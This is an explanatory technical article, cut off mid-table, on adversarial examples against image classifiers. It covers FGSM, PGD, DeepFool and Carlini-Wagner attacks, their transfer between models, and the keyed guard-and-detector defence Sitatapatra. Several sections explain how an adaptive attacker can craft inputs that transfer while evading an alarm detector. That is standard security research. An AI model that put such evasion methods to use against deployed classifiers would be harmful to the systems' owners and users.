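# Pairing a preventive layer with an alarm detector against adversarial inputs

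## Why attacks spread between models, and why a defender might use two layers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph so faintly that a person may not notice, and an image classifier puts the picture in the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) recounts that researchers were fooling spam filters with edited e-mails in 2004. The term came about ten years later, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that very small changes could mislead a deep neural network.

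An adversarial example built on one model often fools another. This effect, called transfer, lets an attacker prepare an attack without access to the target model. Some defences use two layers. A preventive layer is meant to keep the model's answer correct, largely by making attacks built on other models fail. Behind it, an alarm detector flags inputs that are probably adversarial but doesn't correct the answer. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes this design most clearly, attaching a "guard" and a "detector" to each convolutional layer of an image classifier.

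### Building an adversarial example

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe for this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

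x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever raises the loss.

A toy example shows why this works. A linear classifier multiplies four pixel values by the weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, and labels the image "cat" when the sum is above zero. An image with pixel values 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.08, so the classifier labels it "cat". With ε = 0.1, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others, which gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The score falls to 0.25 − 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.24 = −0.06, and the label flips. Each pixel changed by only 0.1, but all four changes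 lowered the score, for a total drop of 0.14.

Goodfellow and colleagues put the shift at εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. In the toy case, that is 0.1 × 0.35 × 4 = 0.14. An image of 100 by 100 pixels with the same average weight has n = 10,000, so an ε of 0.00004 would produce the same shift. That change is far too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. Scores on ordinary images also grow with n, though more slowly when the weights have mixed signs, so this figure overstates the attacker's advantage. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested real networks. They changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used a much larger ε of 0.25, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence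 of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Deep networks are not linear, and it is disputed whether the linearity argument explains their weakness. If the argument held strictly, an image and its FGSM version would lie in a region where the network's output is a linear function of the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that the two images fell in different linear regions, and that the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the target class's raw score changes mostly linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because a path made of many short straight pieces can still be nearly straight. A linear approximation therefore seems accurate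 enough for an attacker to use, even though the strict assumption fails.

Three stronger attacks come up repeatedly in tests of two-layer defences. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test, takes many small FGSM steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the permitted distance from the original. DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest change that works: it treats the boundary between classes as flat near the current image, steps to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty,

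max( max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zₜ , −κ ),

where Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i and t is the wrong class the attacker wants. The number κ is the confidence setting. At κ = 0 the search is satisfied as soon as the wrong class draws level with its nearest rival, while a higher κ demands a wider lead and usually a bigger change to the image.

### How an attack on one model reaches another

Shumailov and colleagues describe a firm that sells a cheap security camera for homes and a more expensive one for bank vaults, both running the same neural network. An attacker cannot experiment in the vault, but he can buy the home camera, spend as long as he likes developing an attack on it, and then use that attack on the bank.

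Here the home camera serves as a surrogate, a model the attacker owns or trains and uses to build attacks on a target they cannot inspect. The surrogate need not be an exact copy of the target. Shumailov and colleagues trained two undefended ResNet18 networks from different random starting values. FGSM with ε = 0.06 cut the attacked network's accuracy to 4.6%, and the same images cut the other network's accuracy from 93.6% to 22.7%. DeepFool transferred far less well, reducing the first network's accuracy to 1.0% but leaving the second's at 88.2%.

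Goodfellow and colleagues argue that attacks carry over between models because the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches. Models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the others. They tested this by building attacks on a deep network and running them on two shallow ones. When a shallow model and the deep network both erred, the shallow model that was roughly linear picked the deep network's wrong class 84.6% of the time. The other, which responds only near particular points in the input space, did so 54.3% of the time. They accept that linearity does not account for every shared mistake, but the gap between these rates is hard to explain if each model's errors are particular to that model.

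How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 classifiers to tell real faces from manipulated ones and attacked each with images built on the others. Averaged over surrogates, transfer was 7.2% for AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and 19.5% for a version of Carlini-Wagner hardened against small rotations and shifts. Then they gave the attacker many surrogates and counted an image as lost if any version of it fooled the target. Even after they excluded surrogates with the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images, the average rose to 64.5%. That is an upper bound, because a real attacker would have to find out which version works. Still, average transfer from one surrogate understates the risk from an attacker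 who has many. The study also bears on the two cameras, because cameras from one production line share both architecture and pretraining. A shared architecture raised AutoAttack's transfer by 22 percentage points, and shared pretraining raised the Carlini-Wagner version's by 21.

It is less clear which surrogates are best. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks transfer more widely from models trained on adversarial examples, apparently because these models rely on general features that other models share. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a surrogate's robustness does not predict transfer. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the first paper compares hardened models with ordinary ones, whereas the second ranks ten hardened models against one another. The second paper's correlations fall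 between −0.5 and 0.5, and ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### What the attacker knows and what stays secret

Any claim about a defence needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes attacker knowledge in its official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The usual division is this:

- A white-box attacker knows everything, including the parameters, and can compute gradients directly.
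- A grey-box attacker knows the design but not the secret values.
- A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. The outputs may be full probabilities or just a label, and there may be a limit on the number of queries.

Serban and colleagues note that the grey-box case is uncommon in this literature and that many researchers treat it as part of the black-box case. It is the central case for the defences discussed here. The camera buyer who extracts the network from his own unit has white-box access to it, and also to the bank's network if the two are identical. The vendor wants him to have only grey-box access to the bank's network.

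The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. Shumailov and colleagues apply this rule to neural networks. Their key is a set of secret values that makes one deployed model differ internally from others of the same design. The vendor can therefore let the architecture, the training data and the defence itself become public, as long as the bank's key stays secret. They suggest a separate key for each bank and perhaps several dozen families of keys for mass-market devices, since a key for every cheap unit would cost too much.

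The analogy has limits. An attacker who can observe the inputs and outputs of a keyed network can still build adversarial examples for that network, as Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge. The key is meant to stop those examples from working on other networks. But two keyed networks still learn the same task from the same data, which, on Goodfellow's account, is why attacks transfer. The key has to create a difference between the networks that training tends to remove, and only experiments can show whether that difference is large enough.

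### Why the layers might cover each other

The case for adding a detector rests on how the size of a change to an input relates to its ability to fool other models. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues measured both in *TREND* (2020). They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied only the random seed. Then they built attacks on one network and counted how many of the successful ones also fooled another.

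| Attack | Overall size of change (L2) | Largest change to any value (L∞) | Share that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.178 | 0.019 | 3.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.413 | 0.008 | 5.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 0.991 | 0.086 | 82.9% |
| PGD | 1.409 | 0.031 | 89.9% |

L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest single change on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks that stop just past the boundary make tiny changes fitted to one network, and they rarely work on another. Raising κ from 0 to 30 increased transfer twentyfold but also made the distance more than five times as large. When Ravikumar and colleagues trained the networks with a different optimiser, Adam, the κ = 30 attack needed a distance of only 0.265, and its transfer fell to 25%.

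A larger change is also easier to notice. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) makes this point about people viewing FGSM images, and Shumailov and colleagues make a similar one about a detector inside the network. They hypothesise that a change which transfers will drive some neurons to unusually high values. In their experiments, the attacks that transferred well usually involved large distortions that set off the alarm, while finer ones failed to transfer. An attacker who makes a change subtle enough to avoid the detector is therefore stopped by the preventive layer.

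The preventive layer can help a detector even when attacks get past it. Carlini and Wagner attacked defensive distillation, which trains a second copy of a network on the first copy's softened outputs. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, transfer came close to 100% when the attack's confidence setting, κ, was 20. Transfer to the distilled network needed κ = 40, and then it succeeded every time. Distillation is therefore useless as a sole defence, and Carlini and Wagner treat it as broken. It might still be worth pairing with a detector, because the higher κ forces the attacker to make larger changes, which are easier to detect.

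The argument for two layers depends on whether the detector starts to flag attacks at a smaller size than they need to transfer. If it does, nothing gets through; if it doesn't, attacks between those two sizes beat both layers. The PGD row in the table gives reason for caution, because PGD changed no value by more than 8/255, about a third of the high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack's maximum, and transferred more often. PGD's L2 distance was larger, however, so whether it counts as a "large" attack depends on the measure. An attacker who knows which measure the detector uses can look for changes that transfer while keeping that measure within its normal range.

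### The arithmetic of joint failure

The key measure for a pair of layers is the undetected success rate, the share of attack inputs that the model misclassifies and the detector does not flag. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 inputs, and 400 get past the preventive layer and cause a wrong answer. If the detector misses 10% of those, 40 succeed undetected, so the undetected success rate is 4%.

The multiplication is valid only if the 10% is the miss rate among attacks that got past the first layer. Published detection rates are often averages over all attacks, which leave a wide range of possible undetected success rates. Suppose a detector misses 10% of all 1,000 attacks, or 100 of them. If the preventive layer had already defeated all 100, the undetected success rate is zero. If all 100 are among the 400 that got through, the undetected success rate is 10%, and the detector's miss rate on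 those 400 is 25%. The complementarity argument in effect assumes that the misses fall mostly on attacks that would have failed anyway.

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack against it. He discards every candidate that his own copy of the detector flags and keeps searching among the rest. As his search improves, the share of successful attacks that the detector misses rises from 10% towards 100%, and the undetected success rate rises from 4% towards 40%. That rate could exceed 40%, because the first layer's pass rate also came from attacks that were not aimed at it. A secret key can slow him down, because attacks that evade the home camera's detector may not evade the bank's.

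An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 4% chance of succeeding undetected, the attacker has an even chance of at least one such success after 17 tries. But the detector flagged at least 360 of the original 1,000 inputs, so the attacker would set off about nine alarms on average before the first undetected success. How much protection those alarms give depends on what they trigger.

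The simplest response is to reject the input. This suits a door lock, which can stay shut, better than a car that has to act on what its camera shows. Another is to send the input to a person, whose workload then depends on the false positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly flags. A camera that classifies one frame per second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so a 1% rate means 864 false alarms, probably too many for a guard to take seriously. Alarms can also reveal a leak. Shumailov and colleagues found that they could often tell which keyed model an attacker had used to build an example, which would let a vendor identify the compromised device and replace the key on the systems that share it. Replacing the key is the slowest of these responses, because the key shapes the network during training and a new key means training a new network.

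## Sitatapatra: how its guard and detector work

Sitatapatra's detector comes from an earlier defence by four of the same researchers, *The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2018). That defence trains an image classifier to keep its internal values within a chosen range on ordinary images, and flags any value outside the range as a sign of attack. Sitatapatra replaces the range with a secret polynomial and adds the guard, which rescales the values that pass from one layer of the network to the next.

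Those internal values are the network's activations. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. A step called ReLU then sets negative numbers to zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and they form the next layer's input.

### The Taboo Trap

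To set the detector's thresholds, the defender runs the training images through an ordinary trained network and records each layer's maximum activation for each image. A layer's threshold is a chosen percentile of these maximums. For example, if a layer's maximums range from 2 to 9 and the chosen percentile gives a threshold of 3, any activation of 3 or more in that layer is taboo, even though many ordinary images still produce one.

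Retraining removes these breaches. Shumailov and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss, equal to the number of activations at or above their thresholds multiplied by a weight λ. Taken literally, this would not work, because a count changes in jumps and provides no gradient. But they also write that training reduces the values of these activations, which would provide a gradient. They keep retraining as long as any clean test image sets off the alarm. When the loss stops falling, they raise λ and take smaller training steps. The finished network needs only one comparison per activation, and it flags an image if any activation reaches its threshold.

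In *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Anderson and Shumailov compare the network to a well-spoken child who starts school and soon uses words that would shock a grandmother. They also describe a more lenient alarm that goes off only when breaches pass a certain level.

The detector caught coarse attacks far better than fine ones. The table shows results for LeNet5, a small network, on the MNIST digits and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. "Flagged" is the share of successful attacks that the detector caught.

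| Attack | LeNet5: fooled | Flagged | Undetected success | ResNet18: fooled | Flagged | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 10% | 7% | 9% | 40% | 1% | 40% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 36% | 27% | 26% | 65% | 16% | 55% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.08 | 88% | 73% | 24% | 92% | 91% | 8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 88% | 11% | 94% | 92% | 8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.07 | 100% | 63% | 37% | 99% | 94% | 6% |
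| DeepFool, 5 steps | 100% | 14% | 86% | 74% | 5% | 70% |

Among the FGSM attacks, ε = 0.04 was the most dangerous on both networks because it was large enough to fool them often but too small to trigger the detector reliably. A third network, the compact MCifarNet, did even worse. FGSM at ε = 0.02 fooled it 96% of the time, and the detector flagged 4% of those images.

The detector missed most of the DeepFool images that fooled the network. On LeNet5 it flagged only 14% of them. On ResNet18 it flagged only 5% of them, though it flagged 71% of the DeepFool images that had failed to fool the network. Averaging over all the ResNet18 images would give a detection rate of about 22%, more than four times the rate for the successful images, which is the one that matters.

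Shumailov and colleagues report a false positive rate below 1%. But their results list 0.02 as the share of correctly classified clean images that the detector flagged, which would be 2% if it is a fraction like the entries around it.

The Taboo Trap's designers accept its weakness against DeepFool because they built it to reject low-compute attacks at scale on cheap hardware. They compared it on LeNet5 with two detectors that need more computation. MagNet caught every DeepFool image and increased the network's multiplications by 20%. A one-layer version of SafetyNet, trained on DeepFool examples, caught 82% and increased them by about 3,600%. The Taboo Trap added no multiplications and caught 99% of FGSM images, but that test used ε = 0.8, a change of four fifths of the range from black to white, so it doesn't show how well the trap detects subtle attacks.

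DeepFool's five gradient steps on a network this small take only a moment on an ordinary computer. But the attacker needs access to the network under attack, because DeepFool's small changes rarely transfer. The trap's worst result therefore matters less if something else stops attacks from transferring between networks, which Sitatapatra's guard is meant to do.

The choice of taboo in the Taboo Trap already acted as a kind of key. Shumailov and colleagues trained LeNet5 with three different taboos. The first set a ceiling in every layer, the second allowed only values up to 1 in the first layer, and the third allowed three separate bands in every layer: 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5. Detection rates were 94%, 92% and 61% respectively for PGD, and 1%, 12% and 6% for DeepFool. They suggested that a vendor could sell a mass-market version with one taboo and an industrial version with another, so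 that attacks developed on the cheap product would fail on the expensive one. The tests did not establish this, because they did not try attacks developed on one version against another.

*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020) describes a later variant that can guarantee detection of changes of certain L∞ sizes, under an assumption the paper calls reasonable.

### The detector's polynomial

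Sitatapatra applies a polynomial f_k to every activation x and compares the result with a threshold t, which must be positive:

f_k(x) = aₙxⁿ + … + a₁x + a₀

g_k(x) = f_k(x) · max(0, sign(f_k(x) − t))

The degree n, the coefficients and the threshold t form the detector's part of the key. The sign is +1 when the polynomial exceeds t and −1 when it is below it, and the maximum turns −1 into 0. So g_k equals f_k for a forbidden activation and zero for a permitted one. During training, Shumailov and colleagues add the absolute values of g_k, summed over every activation in every layer, to the loss. Once the network is in use, a positive g_k signals a probable attack.

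Under the published key 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, an activation of 0.2 gives 0.08 + 0.6 + 5 = 5.68, which is below 6, so it adds no penalty. An activation of 0.5 gives 0.5 + 1.5 + 5 = 7, which adds 7 to the penalty. The polynomial's slope at that point is 4 × 0.5 + 3 = 5, so training has a gradient that pushes the activation down, which the Taboo Trap's count does not provide.

Shumailov and colleagues name four keys, all with second-degree polynomials, but do not solve the inequalities. The quadratic formula gives the permitted ranges:

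| Key | Permitted after the ReLU | Permitted if the check came before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 | 0 to 0.22 | −2.22 to 0.22 |
| 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6 | 0 to 0.28 | −1.78 to 0.28 |
| 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3 | 0 to 10.9 | −0.92 to 10.9 |
| x² − 22x + 120 < 10 | 7.7 to 14.3 | 7.7 to 14.3 |

Sitatapatra's check almost certainly comes after the ReLU, since Shumailov and colleagues attach the modules to each "convolutional layer with ReLU activation" and describe the penalty as a limit on activation values. The order matters because the ReLU removes negative values.

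On that reading, three of the four keys only set an upper limit on activations. The polynomial 2x² + 3x + 5 is equivalent to the rule "no activation above 0.28", and a single comparison could replace it once the network is trained. Any activation allowed under the 0.22 key is also allowed under the 0.28 and 10.9 keys. Two similar polynomials therefore set nearly the same limit, and there is little reason to expect the resulting networks to differ more than two networks trained from different random starting values. If the check came before the ReLU, the two tightest keys would still share most of their range.

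Even a large gap between two ceilings doesn't guarantee that the networks behave differently. If a network keeps its activations under the ceiling of 10.9, dividing one layer's weights and biases by 39 brings that layer's activations under 0.28. Multiplying the next layer's weights by 39 then leaves the network's answers unchanged, so the same adversarial examples fool both versions, and the same images set off both alarms. Training with different starting values and penalties probably won't produce such a rescaled copy, but the detector's penalty doesn't rule one out, so any protection has to come from how training happens to unfold.

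The fourth key is stranger because its range excludes zero. Most ReLU networks leave many neurons at zero for any given image, and each of those would be a breach with a penalty of 120 under this key. A network could avoid breaches only if every neuron stayed active for every clean image, and the ReLU would then have no effect. Moving the check ahead of the ReLU would not help, since the range also excludes negative values. Shumailov and colleagues trained a network with this key and built attacks on it, so either many breaches remained despite the penalty or the published formula omits some detail.

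Sitatapatra tests the effect of similar keys by training LeNet5 networks with various polynomials and attacking each with Carlini-Wagner images built on the others. Images built under the 0.22 key were about as damaging to the 0.28 network as to their own, but the reverse did not hold. The paper concludes that attacks transfer when two polynomials are too similar, which fits the account of keys as ceilings.

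The ceilings explain the asymmetry less well. If they were the only cause, the network with the lower ceiling should be better at flagging attacks from its neighbour, but in the Sitatapatra experiments, detection was easier on the 0.28 network. An attack that works well on a network may also disturb its activations more, or the difference may come from chance in training.

Shumailov and colleagues found that a stricter key, with a narrower permitted range, improves detection but makes the network harder to train. For their main tests, they built attacks on a network with the 0.28 key and sent them to one with the 10.9 key. They say the results are a lower bound on detection because they tried many keys and reported the worst performance. That bound applies only to the keys they tried and the attacks they ran, not to an attacker who designs images to stay under the ceiling. They also tuned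 each network to keep false positives below 1% on the clean evaluation images, so the rate on new images could be higher.

A higher-degree polynomial could define several separate bands, which a ceiling cannot. For example, the product x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4)(x−5) is negative between 0 and 1, between 2 and 3, and between 4 and 5. Adding the same positive constant to both sides of the inequality gives a valid sixth-degree key with the Taboo Trap's three bands. Keys of this kind would separate networks more firmly, because rescaling a layer would not turn one pattern of bands into another with different proportions. However, they would be harder to satisfy in training, and the banded taboo was the weakest of the three taboos against PGD.

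Different layers can also use different keys. With three distinguishable ceilings for each of ResNet18's 17 main convolutional layers, there would be 3¹⁷ combinations, or about 129 million. That count is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can fool the target without setting off its alarm even if he doesn't know the exact key, and two keys that differ in one layer set the same limits on the other sixteen.

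### The guard

The guard changes the activations themselves. It multiplies each channel by a number that depends on the image, on trained parameters and on the key. For a layer's activations x, Shumailov and colleagues define it as

h(x) = x · (γ · pool(x) φ)

Here pool(x) lists each channel's average, and φ is a trained square matrix that mixes those averages into one number per channel. The key is the seed used to generate γ, a list of random constants between 0 and 1, one per channel. Weighting channels by their averages comes from squeeze-and-excitation networks, which use it to emphasise the channels that matter most for a given image.

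Take a layer with two channels, A and B, whose averages on some image are 2 and 1. Let φ have rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8). The mixed value for channel A is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1, and for channel B it is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.2. Two keys then give different multipliers:

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed value | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Constants γ under key 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Multiplier under key 1 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
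| Constants γ under key 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Multiplier under key 2 | 0.33 | 0.96 |

The guard turns an activation of 3 in channel A into 2.97 under key 1 and 0.99 under key 2. In channel B, it turns the same activation into 0.72 under key 1 and 2.88 under key 2. The same multipliers scale the attacker's gradient. If the later layers treat both channels alike, an attack on the network with key 1 will work mainly through channel A, and the network with key 2 reduces that channel's signal to a third of what it is under key 1.

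This is the intended effect, but the example holds φ fixed while the key changes. In Sitatapatra each network learns its own φ, so training can cancel the effect of the key. Multiplying the first column of φ by 3 and the second by 0.25 changes the mixed values to 3.3 and 0.3. Under key 2 the multipliers are then 3.3 × 0.3 = 0.99 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, the same as under key 1. This works for any two sets of constants above zero, because γ only rescales the columns of φ, and training can reverse that rescaling.

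Shumailov and colleagues write that the constants force networks into different local minima, meaning different solutions that training can settle on. Algebraically, though, a network can compute the same functions under any key, so the key can only make different solutions more likely. It can do this because, under ordinary gradient descent, a channel with a small constant learns more slowly, and two networks that emphasise different channels early in training may never converge on the same solution.

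### How the modules fit together

In each layer, the activations pass from the ReLU to the detector, then to the guard, and then to the next convolutional layer. Because the detector only reads the values, a vendor could switch it off in a finished network without changing the network's answers. Removing the guard would break the network, because the guard rescales the values and the later layers have learned to work with rescaled input.

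The guard may also help the detector in the next layer. Its multiplier grows with the channel averages, so if an attack raises every activation in a layer by 10%, the multiplier rises by 10% too, and the guard's output rises by 21%. Unusually strong activations therefore grow as they move through the network, which ought to make them more likely to trigger a later detector. Shumailov and colleagues do not test this.

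According to the Sitatapatra paper, the guard and detector can work together or individually. A network with only the detector still has a preventive element, because the penalty shapes its weights during training, which the paper suggests diversifies the networks. A network with only the guard has no alarm. The tests on LeNet5 compare an undefended network, one with only the detector and one with both modules, so they don't measure the guard on its own.

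The run-time cost is small. The table shows how many arithmetic operations each network needs to classify one image.

| Network | Original | Added by detector | Added by guard | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 480,500 | 28,160 | 7,660 | 7.45% |
| ResNet18 | 37,016,576 | 152,094 | 1,847,106 | 5.40% |
| MCifarNet | 174,301,824 | 715,422 | 646,082 | 0.64% |

Shumailov and colleagues give 0.64% for MCifarNet, though their own counts come to 0.78%. The detector needs little computation because it can evaluate 2x² + 3x + 5 as (2x + 3)x + 5, which takes two multiply-and-add steps, and then make one comparison. Nearly all of the guard's computation in ResNet18 comes from the matrix φ, whose size is the square of the number of channels. A layer with 512 channels needs 262,144 multiplications for the matrix alone, however small its feature maps are.

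The larger expense is training, which the vendor does once per key rather than once per device. The total therefore depends on how many keys the vendor wants in circulation.

### Tracing an attack to its key

Shumailov and colleagues tested how reliably a classifier could identify the key of the network an attack was built on. They generated adversarial images using networks with the four keys above. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on 5,000 of the images and tested it on 10,000 others.

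An F1 score combines precision (how often the classifier is right when it names a key) and recall (the share of each key's images it finds). The classifier's overall F1 was 0.72 for FGSM images and 0.40 for a mixture of FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images. Each image had exactly one source, so these overall scores equal the share of correct answers. Random guessing among four equally common keys would give 0.25.

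| Source key | FGSM only: precision | Recall | All attacks: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| x² − 22x + 120 < 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The two ceilings at 0.22 and 0.28 are hard to tell apart here as well. If each key supplied a quarter of the test images, the FGSM figures imply that the classifier gave at least 90% of the images from these two keys one of their two labels. Its choice between those labels was little better than chance.

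With all attacks mixed together, the classifier labelled more than half of the images as coming from the 0.22 key, and 70% of those labels were wrong. A vendor that acted on every label would replace the keys of many innocent customers. Labels naming the two distinctive keys were correct 81% and 85% of the time, but the classifier found fewer than a third of the images from those keys.

Several images from the same attacker would improve the odds. Again assuming equal shares, the classifier applied the 10.9 key's label to 29% of the images built on that key and to about 2% of the others. Ten images built on that key would therefore get about three such labels, compared with an average of 0.2 for ten images from any other source. This works only if the vendor knows that the ten images belong together and the attacker uses a method that the vendor included in training the classifier. *Adversarial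 Attack Attribution* (2021) addresses part of this problem by trying to identify the attack algorithm and its settings as well as the model.

The abstract of *Sitatapatra* mentions tracing attacks to the individual device, which is possible only when that device has its own key. If thousands of cameras share a key, an attack can be traced only to the group.

### Selling separately keyed families

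Sitatapatra proposes splitting cheap devices into several dozen keyed families so that one attack doesn't work on all of them, following the practice of some pay-TV smartcard makers. If a vendor split a million home cameras evenly into 36 families, and attacks never transferred between families, an attack built on one camera would work on about 28,000 of them.

But an attacker can buy more cameras. If each camera is equally likely to come from any family, about 25 purchases would give him half the families, and about 150 would give him all 36. At a few dollars each, that is a modest budget. The banks are safer from this because their keys are not sold in shops.

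A separate key for every unit would be better, but training a network for each one takes too much computation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, avoid this by training one network and then rewriting its parameters for each buyer. One of their methods adds steep bumps and holes to the network's output, at places unique to each copy. An attacker searching for a misclassified image near the original tends to end up at the nearest bump. Other copies have their bumps elsewhere, so the image usually doesn't fool them. Another method secretly binds each class to a partner class, so that part of the effect of the attacker's changes goes to the partner.

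On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, Zhang and colleagues attacked one copy and tried the resulting images on another. The attack succeeded on the second copy 0.5% of the time with the bumps and holes, compared with 6.5% for networks trained separately from different random values. They used HopSkipJump, which relies only on a network's output labels and searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Such attacks transfer poorly anyway, as the low 6.5% suggests, so the experiment doesn't show how well the copies would resist an attack that pushes images far past the point where the label changes.

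Zhang and colleagues also assume a weaker attacker than Sitatapatra does. Their buyer cannot read the parameters of the purchased copy, perhaps because the vendor has locked them in protected hardware, whereas Shumailov and colleagues' camera buyer may well extract them. All the rewritten copies derive from one original network, so an attacker who could isolate the added bumps might recover something close to that original and build attacks that work on every copy. Sitatapatra trains its networks separately, so they have no common original to recover.

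Both schemes give an attacker with several devices a varied set of surrogates. In a preliminary study of buyers who pool their copies, Zhang and colleagues found that protection weakens gradually as the group grows. The deepfake experiments by Mamede and colleagues suggest a sharper decline for separately trained networks, because an attacker with many surrogates did far better than the average result for a single surrogate implied. A buyer with one camera from each of several dozen families would be in a similar position, and could look for images that fool all his cameras before trying any on the bank.

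## Sitatapatra: what each layer caught, alone and together

Shumailov and colleagues tested an attacker who has only one keyed network, the source. The attacker builds adversarial images on the source and sends them to a target network with the same architecture and a looser key.

Between the heavy distortions that set off the alarm and the fine changes that failed to transfer, moderate changes regularly got past both layers.

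### The experiments and their measures

Shumailov and colleagues ran LeNet5 on the MNIST digits, and MCifarNet and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. One version of their paper includes PGD and a wider range of FGSM sizes. The other includes tests of the detector without the guard, and a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes. The two versions give identical DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner results for the CIFAR-10 networks, so they probably describe the same networks.

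For each attack, the paper reports the source's accuracy, the target's accuracy, the gap between them and a detection rate. A wide gap is meant to show that an attack which fooled the source failed to transfer to the target. The target's accuracy is the better guide, because the gap also narrows when the source becomes harder to fool, even if the target becomes no easier to fool. On ResNet18 with CIFAR-10, averaged over nine attack settings, the gap fell from 31 points without the defence to 26 with it, because the source's accuracy rose from 3% to 10% while the target's rose only from 34% to 35%.

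The paper doesn't define what the detection rate is a share of. In the Taboo Trap paper, Shumailov and colleagues define the equivalent figure as a share of the images that fooled the network, and the arithmetic points the same way here. In the version with CIFAR-100, the accuracies under attack are multiples of 1/1,280 after rounding, so each test probably used 1,280 images. Most of the detection rates are not multiples of 1/1,280, so they are unlikely to be shares of all the images. On the Taboo Trap's definition,

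undetected success rate = (1 − target accuracy) × (1 − detection rate).

For example, one Carlini-Wagner attack left MCifarNet with 11.5% accuracy, so the network misclassified 88.5% of the images. The detector flagged 67.4% of those, which leaves 29% of all the images misclassified and undetected.

This figure includes images that the network would have misclassified anyway, about 10% for MCifarNet and 6% for ResNet18. Those baselines are uncertain, because the paper lists the same clean accuracies, to a hundredth of a point, for the defended and undefended versions of all three networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Separately trained networks would hardly ever match so exactly, so the figures for the defended networks were probably copied from the undefended ones. Only the CIFAR-100 figures differ. The source network, which has a strict key, scored 67.8%, compared with 71.7% for its undefended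 version, while the target network, which has a loose key, scored about the same as its undefended version. This fits the paper's remark that strict keys make training harder.

### Where the two layers cover each other

The table shows DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner results on the two CIFAR-10 networks. The step is how far the Carlini-Wagner search moves in each iteration. The high-confidence version accepts an image only if the source gives the wrong class a probability of at least 99.9%. "Before" and "after" are the target's accuracy without and with the defence.

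| Attack | MCifarNet: before | After | Flagged | Undetected success | ResNet18: before | After | Flagged | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, 50 steps | 27% | 76% | 1% | 23% | 88% | 77% | 8% | 21% |
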